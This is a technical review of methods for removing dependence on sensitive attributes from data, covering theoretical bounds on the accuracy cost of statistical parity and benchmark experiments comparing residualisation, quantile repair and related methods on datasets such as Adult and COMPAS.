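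Suppose the best possible classifier, a model that predicts yes or no, misclassifies 10 per cent of people. The best classifier that satisfies statistical parity misclassifies 14 per cent, and the best one trained on the altered data misclassifies 17 per cent. Requiring parity then adds 4 percentage points of error. Training on the altered data adds another 3, which Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, call the cost of fair representation.

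### The price of parity for yes/no predictions

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies statistical parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ | base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1 |.

If 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other succeed, the error rates sum to at least 0.30. The classifier must therefore be wrong about at least 15 per cent of the people in one of the groups. The proof is short:

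1. Each wrong prediction changes the number of predicted successes in a group by one. A group's error rate is therefore at least the gap between the share predicted to succeed and the share that does succeed.
2. Under parity, the classifier predicts success for the same share r of both groups. Its error rates are at least |0.50 − r| and |r − 0.20|.
3. Whatever r is, these two distances add up to at least 0.30, the distance from 0.20 to 0.50.

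The proof does not depend on the features or the algorithm, so the bound applies to every method, even when the features determine the outcome completely. A classifier given everyone's true outcome can meet the bound exactly by selecting 35 per cent of each group, which wrongly rejects 15 per cent of the first group and wrongly accepts 15 per cent of the second.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. Suppose the group with the lower base rate makes up a tenth of the population and the classifier selects 50 per cent of everyone. It can then classify the whole majority correctly and 30 per cent of the minority incorrectly, for an overall error rate of only 3 per cent. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error rate can be low even when the error rate in a small group is high.

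When base rates are equal, the bound is zero, and on the chest images described earlier it is only 0.013. Parity may still reduce accuracy in such cases. Suppose that 40 per cent of each group succeed, and that the features predict success perfectly in one group but not at all in the other. The most accurate classifier selects the 40 per cent of the first group who succeed and nobody from the second, with error rates of 0 and 0.40. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity also selects a random 40 per cent of the second group, which raises the error rate there to 0.48.

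If the groups' selection rates still differ, their error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in selection rates. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a classifier that selects 40 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of the other just passes the 80 per cent rule, and its error rates sum to at least 0.22, compared with 0.30 when selection rates are equal. A similar bound holds for partly repaired data. The random repair of del Barrio and colleagues limits the difference between the groups in the probability of any event to 1 − λ, so with the same base rates and λ = 0.9, the error rates of any downstream model sum to at least 0.20.

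All of these figures are lower bounds on total error, and a model may exceed them before anyone tries to make it fair. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on their version of the Adult data, the gap between men's and women's base rates gives a bound of 0.197. An ordinary neural network already had error rates summing to 0.275, so the theorem does not imply that parity would have reduced accuracy.

They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict people's sex from the first network's internal features. At a moderate setting, the difference in selection rates fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7 to 16.6 per cent. Making the adversary's influence ten times stronger reduced the difference only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the error rate to 20.1 per cent.

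Zhao and Gordon also proved that removing dependence can bring the groups' error rates closer together if there is little noise in the outcomes and the best decision rule is similar in both groups. On the Adult data, though, the difference between the groups' error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 percentage points.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) avoids the bound by requiring features to have the same distribution in both groups only among people with the same outcome. A perfect predictor then remains possible even when base rates differ. Any classifier trained on such features has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. It need not satisfy statistical parity, but its selection rates cannot differ by more than the base rates do. Unlike residualisation and quantile repair, the method requires outcome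 data to learn the features.

### The price of parity for numerical predictions

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the bound to predictions of a quantity. Under statistical parity, the average absolute errors in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The sum of the groups' RMSEs is at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions.

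In case A, the groups' average outputs are 20 and 12 units. If both distributions have the same bell shape, the bound is 8 units on either measure. Without noise, the model trained on adjusted experience would be off by exactly 4 units for everyone, so its errors would meet the bound. With noise, the original model already has an RMSE of 4 in each group, so the bound on RMSE does not require an increase.

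For squared error, theorems give the exact minimum loss in accuracy as well as a bound. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) divides the error of any prediction into the error of the best unrestricted prediction, which no method can avoid, and the average squared distance between that prediction and the one made. Moving each group's best predictions to the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' predictions makes this distance as small as parity allows.

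In case A, the barycentre lies midway between the two groups' best predictions, so every prediction moves by 4 units. The resulting RMSE equals that of the model trained on residualised experience, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from requiring parity, and using a fair representation adds nothing to it.

Xu and Strohmer also prove that the best compromises between accuracy and parity lie on the straight path from the original predictions to the barycentre. Halfway along that path in case A, each prediction has moved by 2 units, the gap between the groups' average predictions has fallen from 8 to 4, and the RMSE is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5. Removing the first half of the gap adds about 0.5 units to the RMSE and removing the second half adds another 1.2, so partial repair can be worthwhile.

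### Why independence demands more than parity

In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue that making all the features independent of the sensitive attribute is a stronger requirement than a particular prediction task needs. They measure dependence by the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation,

ρ(X, A) = sup E[ f(X) g(A) ],

where X stands for all the features together and A for the sensitive attribute. The functions f and g turn each of them into a single number with an average of zero and a variance of one. E denotes the average over the population, and sup means the highest value that any choice of f and g can reach or approach. In other words, an analyst may recode the features in any way, recode the attribute in any way, and then calculate an ordinary correlation. The measure is the strongest correlation obtainable.

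The measure ρ runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when the features and the attribute are independent. The residualised Medicare column described earlier has an ordinary correlation of zero with the group, but its ρ is 1 because an analyst can recover the group by recoding the values 1.1 and 0.1 as "group A" and the other two as "group B".

The first proposition of Sohn and colleagues is that a prediction u(X), calculated from the features alone, never depends on the attribute more than the features do:

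ρ(u(X), A) ≤ ρ(X, A).

This is because any recoding of the prediction is also a recoding of the features, so a search for the strongest correlation with the features includes every correlation that a search over the prediction could find. Independent features therefore guarantee parity, but predictions can also satisfy parity when the features depend on the sensitive attribute, as an invented example shows.

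A clinic wants to predict who will stay healthy from a blood measurement with four levels. People at levels 2 and 3 stay healthy, and people at levels 1 and 4 fall ill. Groups A and B are the same size. Group A is split evenly between levels 1 and 2, and group B is split evenly between levels 3 and 4. The measurement determines each person's group, so ρ(X, A) = 1. But predicting that people at levels 2 and 3 will stay healthy is always correct and selects half of each group, so the prediction has zero correlation with the group.

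The base rates are equal here, so a perfect prediction already satisfies parity, and parity requires no loss of accuracy. Residualisation, quantile repair and joint repair nevertheless all raise everyone in group A by one level and lower everyone in group B by one level.

| | Original level | Outcome | Repaired level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of group A | 1 | Ill | 2 |
| Upper half of group A | 2 | Healthy | 3 |
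| Lower half of group B | 3 | Healthy | 2 |
| Upper half of group B | 4 | Ill | 3 |

Half the people at each repaired level are healthy, so the column no longer helps predict health. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, and the entire loss is a cost of fair representation.

It is just as easy to invent a case with no loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender's records contain applicants' repayment history, which has the same distribution in both groups, and their postcode, which differs between the groups but has no bearing on repayment. The two features together depend on the group, but a prediction from repayment history alone does not. Replacing the postcodes with random ones would make the features independent of the group without reducing accuracy.

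The proposition applies to both the clinic and the lender. It shows that independence of all the features is the stronger requirement, but it doesn't quantify the accuracy lost. Sohn and colleagues say only that full independence may penalise a model too heavily, and they use experiments to compare their method with others. Their method penalises the dependence of a model's predictions, rather than its features, on the attribute.

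### Repairing data for one known outcome

Agarwal and Deshpande proved that the cost of fair representation can always be reduced to zero if whoever alters the data knows which yes/no outcome people will predict from them. In the clinic's case, it would be enough to replace levels 2 and 3 with one code and levels 1 and 4 with another. Each code would then contain half of each group, and a model could still predict health perfectly. The general construction has three steps:

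1. Within each group, rank people by their probability of success, given their features and their group.
2. Cut both rankings at the same percentiles, namely all those at which the probability changes in either group.
3. Replace each person's record with the number of the slice in which the person falls.

Every slice contains the same share of each group, so the new records are independent of group membership. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity selects the same top share of both rankings, and its cutoff can always be one of the chosen percentiles. A model trained on the slices can therefore reproduce that classifier exactly.

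If many people have identical records, a cut can fall among them, and chance then decides who goes into which slice. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example with two equally large groups. Everyone in group A has the same record, and three-quarters of them succeed. Half of group D also has that record, and half of those people succeed. The rest of group D has a different record and always fails. A rule without randomness must accept all of group A or none of it, so it can achieve parity only by accepting everybody or nobody, and either way it is wrong half the time. Accepting a random half of group A and the half of group D that shares its record reduces the error rate to 37.5 per cent.

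Because of the randomness, the same person could receive a different decision on applying again. The construction also assumes that the true probabilities are known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from a sample. More seriously, the new column is useful only for the outcome it was made for. If a second clinic wants to predict an illness that affects the upper half of each group, the codes made for the first clinic are no help. Quantile repair, however, which ruined the first clinic's prediction, leaves the second clinic's perfect.

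However, an exact fit to one outcome may not be necessary. Xu and Strohmer altered both the features and the recorded outcomes using a linear approximation to the barycentre. In their experiments, models trained on the altered data were almost as accurate as models whose predictions they corrected afterwards.

### When nobody knows how the data will be used

The case for full independence is strongest when the data will pass to someone else. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) considers three parties: a credit bureau that prepares the data, a bank that uses them to make decisions, and a government regulator. The bank cares about accuracy and may not care about fairness. If the bureau removes the dependence before handing over the data, the regulator does not have to inspect or trust the bank's models. The paper calls the accuracy given up for this assurance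 the "cost of mistrust".

Let b be the lowest average of the two groups' error rates that anyone can achieve when guessing people's group from the cleaned data. McNamara and colleagues prove that any decision based only on those data has selection rates that differ between the groups by at most 1 − 2b. If the best guesser correctly identifies 55 per cent of each group, b is 0.45 and the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. This bound holds even if the bureau does not know which outcome the bank will predict.

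The estimate of b has to be trustworthy, and McNamara and colleagues warn that a party interested only in accuracy could make the data look fair by testing them with a weak guesser. Estimates from a limited sample are also uncertain. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, by Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), addresses this with a method that, with high probability, keeps unfairness below a user-chosen limit for all downstream models and tasks.

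Even features that are independent of the sensitive attribute may not be enough if a later user can choose any column as the outcome or add the attribute back. Xu and Strohmer therefore discuss a stronger condition, in which the features and the outcome together are independent of the attribute. This condition reduces accuracy more, but they recommend it when nobody knows in advance which columns will be features and which will be the outcome.

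These guarantees hold only for the population on which the bureau repaired the data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that no fixed alteration can guarantee parity for every population unless it permits only constant decisions, such as accepting everybody. For example, the repaired test scores from earlier average 475 for both men and women nationally, but a university might attract female applicants only from the top half of the women's distribution and male applicants from the whole of the men's. If it accepts everyone above 475, it accepts all the women and half the men.

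Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch where the ratio of applicants from the two groups differs from the ratio in the training data. Parity compares the rates within each group, so a different ratio would not break it by itself. The composition of at least one group has to change, as in the university example. The objection still holds, because applicants do differ between universities, branches and years.

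The protection also covers only statistical parity. Lechner and colleagues prove that no single alteration of the data can guarantee equal false positive and false negative rates for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions in both, unless the groups' base rates are equal in each task. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several definitions of fairness at once when exact ones are impossible.

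### An upper bound on the price of repair

The theorem of Zhao and Gordon gives a minimum for the error. del Barrio and colleagues looked for a maximum for the loss. They compare the best classifier trained on fully repaired data with the best classifier that has the original features and the sensitive attribute, so their bound covers the price of parity and the cost of fair representation together:

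increase in error rate ≤ 2√2 × K × D.

D is the root-mean-square distance that the repair moves a record, and K is the maximum rate at which the probability of success changes with the features. The bound relies on the fact that moving a record by a distance d changes its probability of success by at most K × d. Small moves can therefore worsen a classifier's predictions only for people whose chances were close to even, and mistakes about those people reduce accuracy only slightly.

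D is smallest when the repair moves both groups to their Wasserstein barycentre, and del Barrio and colleagues offer this as a justification for choosing it. For two groups, D then equals √(π₀π₁) × W, where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. (The last line of their derivation gives a different expression, which does not follow from the line before.)

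In the worked example, the repair moves everyone's experience by 2 years. Suppose the employer predicts a yes/no outcome, such as whether an applicant will complete the training, and an extra year of experience never raises the probability by more than 2 percentage points. The bound is 2√2 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.11, so the error rate rises by at most 11 percentage points. If a year can add 10 points, the bound is 0.57, which is useless because random guessing is wrong only half the time. For the clinic's measurement, the bound is 2.8 and the actual loss is 0.5. The theorem is informative when the groups are close together or the features affect the outcome only gradually.

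It also requires people with the same features to have the same probability of success in both groups, a condition that its statement omits. Suppose the features are already independent of the group, but everyone in one group succeeds and everyone in the other fails. The repair then leaves the features unchanged, so the bound is zero. But a classifier given the group can predict every outcome correctly, while any classifier that satisfies parity has error rates in the two groups that sum to at least 1, by Zhao and Gordon's theorem. The condition holds in case A, where a year of experience is worth the same in both groups.

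### Error against recorded outcomes

All of these theorems measure error against the outcomes in the data, so they cannot distinguish case A from case C. If police records show that 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another reoffended, but the true rate is 35 per cent in both, the minimum sum of the error rates is 0.30 when measured against the records and zero when measured against the true outcomes. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) instead assumes a particular process by which the labels became biased and works out which classifier a parity requirement would then select.

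## Accuracy in experiments on tabular data

The theorems set limits on the loss of accuracy, but only an experiment can measure the loss in a particular dataset. Researchers usually remove the dependence, train a downstream model on the altered records and count its errors on held-out records. Published results for attempts at full removal range from no detectable loss to accuracy no better than guessing. Some of this variation reflects real differences between datasets, but much of it comes from the choice of accuracy measure and downstream model, and from methods that left most of the dependence in place.

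### The first measurements

Feldman and colleagues tested quantile repair on three datasets. The Adult data describe 48,842 Americans, and the task is to predict which earn more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The German credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, whom the researchers divided by age at 25. The third dataset covers 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about race discrimination. The researchers made 21 versions of each dataset: the original, and ten strengths of each of their two forms of partial repair, up to full repair.

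On Adult and German credit, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two outcomes with a straight boundary. They measured its utility, defined as one minus the balanced error rate, which is the average of the model's accuracy on actual successes and its accuracy on actual failures. Guessing scores 50 per cent, however common success is.

Both models violated the 80 per cent rule before the repair and satisfied it after full repair. Utility fell only from about 74 to 72 per cent on Adult, but it fell from about 72 to 50 per cent on German credit, which made the repaired German data useless for prediction. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the credit decisions recorded in the German data caused the larger drop.

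They also repaired the Adult dataset for gender and race at once, treating each combination as a separate group. The loss of accuracy was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for one attribute alone, rather than to their sum. They attribute this partly to the dataset's size, which left enough people in every group.

Five years later, He and colleagues measured the effect of residualisation. On simulated data with two features, it lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression from 87.0 to 81.1 per cent. Before residualisation, one of the two groups made up 76.2 per cent of the people for whom the model predicted one outcome and 36.5 per cent of those for whom it predicted the other. Afterwards, the shares were 62.7 and 52.9 per cent. The gap between the shares, which would be zero under statistical parity, therefore shrank by about three-quarters.

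On German credit, He and colleagues trained five kinds of model on fully residualised features. Logistic regression classified about 74 per cent of borrowers correctly, and the other four models about 75 per cent. Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier collapse to chance comes from the difference in measures. He and colleagues measured plain accuracy, and 71 per cent of the borrowers in their test were good risks. A model that approves everybody would therefore have an accuracy of 71 per cent and a utility of 50 per cent. Their models were only three or four points more accurate than such a model. Their table also compares these models with other fairness methods, not with the same models trained on unaltered features, so it does not show how much residualisation reduced accuracy.

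The two teams also altered different data. Feldman and colleagues kept only the features whose values have a natural order, while He and colleagues used all 61 columns. He and colleagues name gender as the sensitive attribute for German credit and age for Adult, but their figures suggest that they swapped the two labels. They report that always guessing the larger group is right for 67 per cent of people in Adult. That fits gender much better than age, because the base rates given earlier imply that about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men. If the labels are swapped, both teams removed dependence on age from German credit, rather than protecting different groups.

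The loss of age-related signal does not easily explain a fall to chance. The age groups' base rates differ by 15 percentage points, so Zhao and Gordon's bound only requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.15. Quantile repair also preserves everyone's rank within their group, and with it much of the information about who repays. The small sample may have contributed to the fall. A third of the 1,000 borrowers went into the test set, and the size of the smaller age group limited how finely the program could divide the ranks in both groups.

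### Leakage to non-linear models

To check how much their models still revealed about the sensitive attribute, He and colleagues also trained a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predicted probability. They tried both a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the second model and kept the better result. On Adult, always guessing the larger group is right 67 per cent of the time. The second model did no better than this when given the predictions of a logistic regression, but it reached 73 per cent with those of a non-linear support vector machine and 72 per cent with those of a random forest. The features were uncorrelated with the attribute in every case, but the support vector machine and the random forest had used forms of dependence that correlation does not measure.

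A guesser that does no better than the baseline is weak evidence of safety when one group is much larger. Suppose four-fifths of borrowers belong to the larger group, and a certain prediction is twice as common in the smaller one. The odds that a borrower with this prediction belongs to the larger group drop from 4:1 to 2:1. The best guess is still the larger group, so the guesser's accuracy stays at 80 per cent even though the prediction is informative about group membership. On German credit, all five models of He and colleagues scored exactly 80 per cent, the baseline. They recognise the problem and point out that the test works better on COMPAS, where the two racial groups are nearly equal in size.

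Newer models can predict the sensitive attribute almost perfectly from residualised features. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, studied neural networks already trained on many other tables. Given some labelled records from a new table, such a model predicts the outcomes of further records without more training. The researchers applied Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover at full strength to eight datasets, then used two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL, to predict the sensitive attribute. The models were right for between 64 and 92 per cent of people when given the original features, and for practically everyone in all eight datasets when given the residualised ones.

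Residualisation had thus added information about the attribute, as it did in the Medicare column described earlier. Any column with few distinct values has the same weakness. The effect of residualisation on predictions of the outcome varied. The table gives TabPFN's results for five tasks from the American Community Survey, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, in percentage points.

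| Task | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after | Sex predicted correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.8% → 81.4% | 14.2 → 26.8 | 77% → 100% |
| Employment | 82.2% → 82.4% | 1.1 → 3.9 | 64% → 100% |
| Public health insurance | 84.7% → 84.6% | 1.8 → 1.6 | 91% → 100% |
| Commuting time | 70.5% → 70.4% | 9.8 → 9.8 | 76% → 100% |
| Moving house | 76.9% → 76.9% | 2.3 → 6.3 | 68% → 100% |

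Accuracy did not fall, because a model that can determine everyone's sex can in effect add back whatever the program subtracted. On the income task, the model also gained sex as a useful predictor, so accuracy rose slightly while the parity gap nearly doubled. On two of the tasks, this information made no noticeable difference to the gap. If residualisation does not reduce a flexible model's accuracy, the removed dependence may therefore have been irrelevant to the outcome, or the model may have recovered it.

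As a remedy, Kenfack and colleagues recommend residualising the labelled examples but leaving the new records as they are. On the income task, TabPFN could then correctly predict sex for only 54 per cent of people, and the parity gap was smaller than with unaltered data. New applicants also don't need to state their sex.

Training on adjusted data and then predicting from unadjusted data would not work for a linear model, however. In case A of the worked example, a model trained on adjusted experience assigns two units of output to each year of experience. Applied to unadjusted experience, it gives the same predictions as a model trained only on unadjusted data, so the employer would have removed none of the dependence on the sensitive attribute. In case B, where the records of experience were wrong, the model would apply the correct weight to those wrong records. Its RMSE would be 5.7, worse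 than the original model's 5.2.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on fairness methods, repeats Fairlearn's advice that CorrelationRemover best suits linear and generalised linear models. These do not include ensembles of decision trees, which are among the most accurate and widely used models for tabular data.

### Residualisation and quantile repair compared

*FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) compared the two methods on five datasets using XGBoost, a program that builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The figures below are averages over five rounds, each holding out a different fifth of the data. Accuracy is in per cent and the parity gap in percentage points.

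| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy: original | Residualised | Quantile repair | Parity gap: original | Residualised | Quantile repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 66.5 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.9 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Adult, sex | 87.2 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 16.1 |
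| Adult, race | 87.2 | 87.1 | 83.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| Census income, sex | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Credit default, sex | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Residualisation never reduced accuracy by as much as one percentage point, but it hardly changed the parity gap. On Adult, it altered 96 to 99 per cent of the entries in the training data, yet men were still about 18 percentage points more likely than women to receive a prediction of high income. XGBoost may have recovered the attribute, as TabPFN did, or it may have used non-linear proxies. In either case, the small loss of accuracy came from a removal that had little effect on decisions.

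Quantile repair narrowed the gaps between groups more, but it also lowered accuracy more. On Adult it narrowed the gap between racial groups by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Reversing just enough of the original model's decisions in the smaller group to narrow the gap by the same amount would affect 3.3 per cent of that group. Because the group forms at most half the population, overall accuracy would fall by less than 1.7 points even if every reversal turned a correct decision into a mistake. The same reasoning gives a maximum loss of 1.0 point for sex on Adult, where the repair lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and 0.4 points for race on COMPAS, where it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Across these three tests, anyone able to adjust the finished model's decisions could therefore have avoided most of the lost accuracy. Such adjustments raise the problem of disparate treatment,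 as does quantile repair.

For sex on COMPAS, the repair narrowed the gap by 3.9 points and lowered accuracy by only half a point. Deleting the sex column did slightly better, with a gap of 10.8 points and an accuracy of 66.8 per cent. But deletion is not reliable, since the gap for race on the same dataset widened from 14.4 to 20.7 points when Bian removed the race column.

Two details suggest that the benchmark tested a weak version of quantile repair. First, the repair changed less than 1 per cent of the entries in Adult. Bian had converted every category, such as each occupation, into a separate yes/no column, and Johndrow and Lum pointed out that the plain algorithm cannot equalise such columns. Most proxies in Adult therefore probably went unrepaired. Second, in five of Bian's seven tests, switching each person's recorded attribute changed the model's predictions more after quantile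 repair than before it. Either the switched records went through the repair for the other group, or the model still had the attribute among its inputs. If it had the attribute, the model could have reversed the repair, and the parity gaps would understate what the method can do.

Bian introduced a rival method, FairSHAP, which makes far fewer changes to the data. It pairs each person with a similar member of the other group who had the same outcome. It then uses SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to find the entries that make the model most sensitive to the attribute, and replaces them with the partner's. For sex on Adult, FairSHAP changed about 0.1 per cent of the entries and achieved a slightly smaller parity gap than quantile repair (15.6 points) with higher accuracy (86.9 per cent). For race on Adult, its accuracy was again much higher, at 87.2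 per cent, but its gap of 8.5 points was wider than quantile repair's 7.0. FairSHAP does not try to make the features independent of the attribute, so it lacks the guarantees that independence brings.

### Comparisons with other fairness methods

Another way to reduce dependence is to select records instead of altering features. Kenfack and colleagues kept only examples whose sensitive attribute a separate classifier could not determine with confidence. On the income task, this narrowed TabPFN's parity gap from 14.2 to 8.9 points and reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 80.1 per cent. On the health insurance task, where the gap was already below 2 points, accuracy fell by 3 points and the gap did not shrink. The classifier could identify the sex of most people in that dataset, so the selection discarded many examples.

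*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared several methods on synthetic data, generated with random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. It found that quantile repair had only "limited corrective power". Reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others, lowered accuracy, but by less than quantile repair or a method that replaces all the features with a learned code. The ranking hardly changed when the noise was reduced and the synthetic data became more useful. The results may not hold for original records, because the noise disturbs the distributions that a repair is meant to match.

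*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) reports the more favourable result that a mapping can decorrelate whole records from the sensitive attribute with little loss of accuracy, whether or not the program that constructs the mapping has access to the attribute. Removal was nearly complete in all but one of the combinations of fairness criteria that the paper examined. Unlike residualisation and quantile repair, the mapping takes the outcome into account, so the result fits Agarwal and Deshpande's theorem that a representation made for one known outcome need not reduce accuracy more than parity itself does.

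Sohn and colleagues also designed their method around a known outcome. They jointly train a neural network that alters the data and a model that predicts the outcome from the altered data. The network is trained to keep these predictions accurate while making them less dependent on the sensitive attribute, within a limit on how much it may change each feature. Others can then train their own models on the altered data.

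Their only comparison with quantile repair and joint repair is a simulation with one feature X, an attribute A that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome

Y = (2A − 1) sin X + 2AX + noise.

In group 0, the outcome is −sin X plus noise, and in group 1 it is sin X + 2X plus noise. X follows a bell curve centred on 0 in group 0 and on 1 in group 1. With a single feature and groups of equal size, quantile repair and joint repair both shift each group by half a unit towards the other. Sohn and colleagues' method achieved a better balance between accuracy and parity with all three downstream models they tried.

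In the simulation, the same value of X still goes with very different outcomes in the two groups after the shift, and no repair that adjusts X alone can reconcile them. Sohn and colleagues also let their program alter the recorded outcomes in the training data, which the two older methods leave unchanged. The result supports their argument that knowing the task helps, but it does not indicate how large the advantage would be on real records.

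For their experiments on real data they used Adult and two tasks from the American Community Survey. The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult and disability for the other two. They trained five kinds of downstream model and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Without any attempt at fairness, the models scored as follows:

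| Downstream model | Adult | Employment | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.760 |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.749 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.727 |
| Neural network | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.725 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.702 |

On the health insurance task, altering the features with the smallest of three budgets had little effect on AUC, which went from 0.725 to 0.715 for the neural network and from 0.727 to 0.731 for the random forest. With the largest budget, the scores fell to 0.658 and 0.678, a drop about as large as that from replacing the best of the five models with the worst.

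When Sohn and colleagues let their program change the outcomes as well, the neural network's AUC with the smallest budget rose to 0.804, well above its score on the original data. But they calculated this figure against the altered outcomes, so it shows that the altered data are easier to predict and is not evidence of greater accuracy about real people.

The rival methods in these tests included reweighing, two programs that generate new or blended records, and FairRR, which randomly changes some of the recorded outcomes. Residualisation, quantile repair and joint repair were not among them. The method of Sohn and colleagues generally gave slightly better trade-offs than its rivals, though the ranking depended on the downstream model. FairRR did well with boosted trees but badly with nearest neighbours, and reweighing was at its best with boosted trees.

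Sohn and colleagues also compared their method with two that build fairness into model training. These achieved slightly better trade-offs, as they had expected, because such methods can optimise the model that will make the decisions. Someone who controls the training of that model, and needs no other, therefore has little reason to alter the data first.

### What the benchmark datasets can show

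Results are difficult to compare across these studies. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) notes that methods for altering data have received less attention than other fairness methods and lack standard evaluation tools, and it offers a software framework to provide them. Common software would remove some of the differences in measures and settings but would not fix the limitations of the datasets.

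German credit is too small to settle most questions about how much accuracy is lost through removal. It has 1,000 borrowers, so each of Bian's five test sets contained 200, and an accuracy of 66.5 per cent on 200 people has a standard error of 3.3 points. A loss like the two points that Feldman and colleagues found on Adult would be too small to detect. Moreover, about 70 per cent of the borrowers are good risks, so Bian's original model was less accurate than a rule that approves everyone. An experiment cannot show that removal destroys useful predictions if the original model made none. Adult is large enough for differences of one point to be meaningful, at least when the method gives stable results.

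A dataset may also contain almost no disparity to remove. On the census income data, the original model's selection rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 points. All the methods in Bian's benchmark left both accuracy and this gap almost unchanged, and a researcher who averaged over datasets would count this as evidence that removal is harmless. The size of the disparity also depends on the sensitive attribute. On the health insurance task, Kenfack and colleagues found a parity gap of less than 2 points between men and women, while Sohn and colleagues found severe disparities between people with and without disabilities.

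The firefighter data do not record how well anyone performed after promotion, so Feldman and colleagues treated everyone with a combined exam score of at least 70 per cent as a true success. Because the combined score is also one of the features, the original data predict the outcome perfectly, and any repair that moves someone across the threshold counts as an error. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the exam may not measure a firefighter's ability well. Their experiment can show how far a repair departs from the exam results, but not whether it selects worse firefighters.

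The other datasets have real outcomes, but accuracy still measures agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased as in case C. This is less of a problem for leakage tests, which require only a correct record of the sensitive attribute. The finding that TabPFN can recover sex from residualised features therefore holds whether or not the recorded outcomes are biased.

Because the data are old, the figures are a limited guide to present-day decisions. Adult was added to a public repository in 1996, when $50,000 bought roughly twice as much as it does now, and the relations between sex, occupation and pay have changed since. A lender can use such data to test whether a program removes the intended dependence, but to find out how much accuracy it will lose, it has to repeat the experiment on its own recent applicants with the model it intends to use.

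## How removal distorts relations among features

A model's accuracy reveals little about how removal changed the records used to train it. Comparing the altered records with the originals reveals more, and errors in recorded outcomes don't affect the comparison because it doesn't use outcomes. The comparison measures only how much the data changed, and that change may have made them more or less accurate.

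### Plausible columns, implausible people

The quantile repair of Feldman and colleagues "strongly preserves rank", as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, a 2021 survey, puts it, but only in one column at a time. Suppose six job applicants, three from each of two groups, have these ages and years of work:

| | Age | Years of work | Implied starting age | Repaired age | Repaired years of work | Implied starting age |
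|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Group A | 45 | 27 | 18 | 35 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| Group A | 60 | 42 | 18 | 45 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| Group B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Group B | 25 | 7 | 18 | 35 | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| Group B | 30 | 1 | 29 | 45 | 6.5 | 38.5 |

The repair turns the 20-year-old with two years of work into a 25-year-old with 14.5 years of work, who must have started at the age of ten. This happens because the repair matches the applicant's age and work experience to different people in group A. The applicant is the youngest in group B, so the repair averages 20 with 30, the age of the youngest person in group A. But two years of work is the middle value in group B, so the repair averages it with 27 years, the middle value in group A.

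Each column looks normal on its own, since 25 is an ordinary age and 14.5 years is an ordinary career length. The problem appears when a person reads the whole record or a program combines the two columns, for example to calculate the age when someone started work.

The repair is harmless if the ranks in the two columns agree. If the last applicant had 12 years of work instead of one, all six repaired applicants would have started work at 18. Joint repair also avoids the problem, because the method of del Barrio and colleagues averages whole records. If everyone in the original data started work at 18 or later, the average of any two records also implies a starting age of at least 18. Averaging can still produce impossible values in other fields, such as a marital status halfway between single and married.

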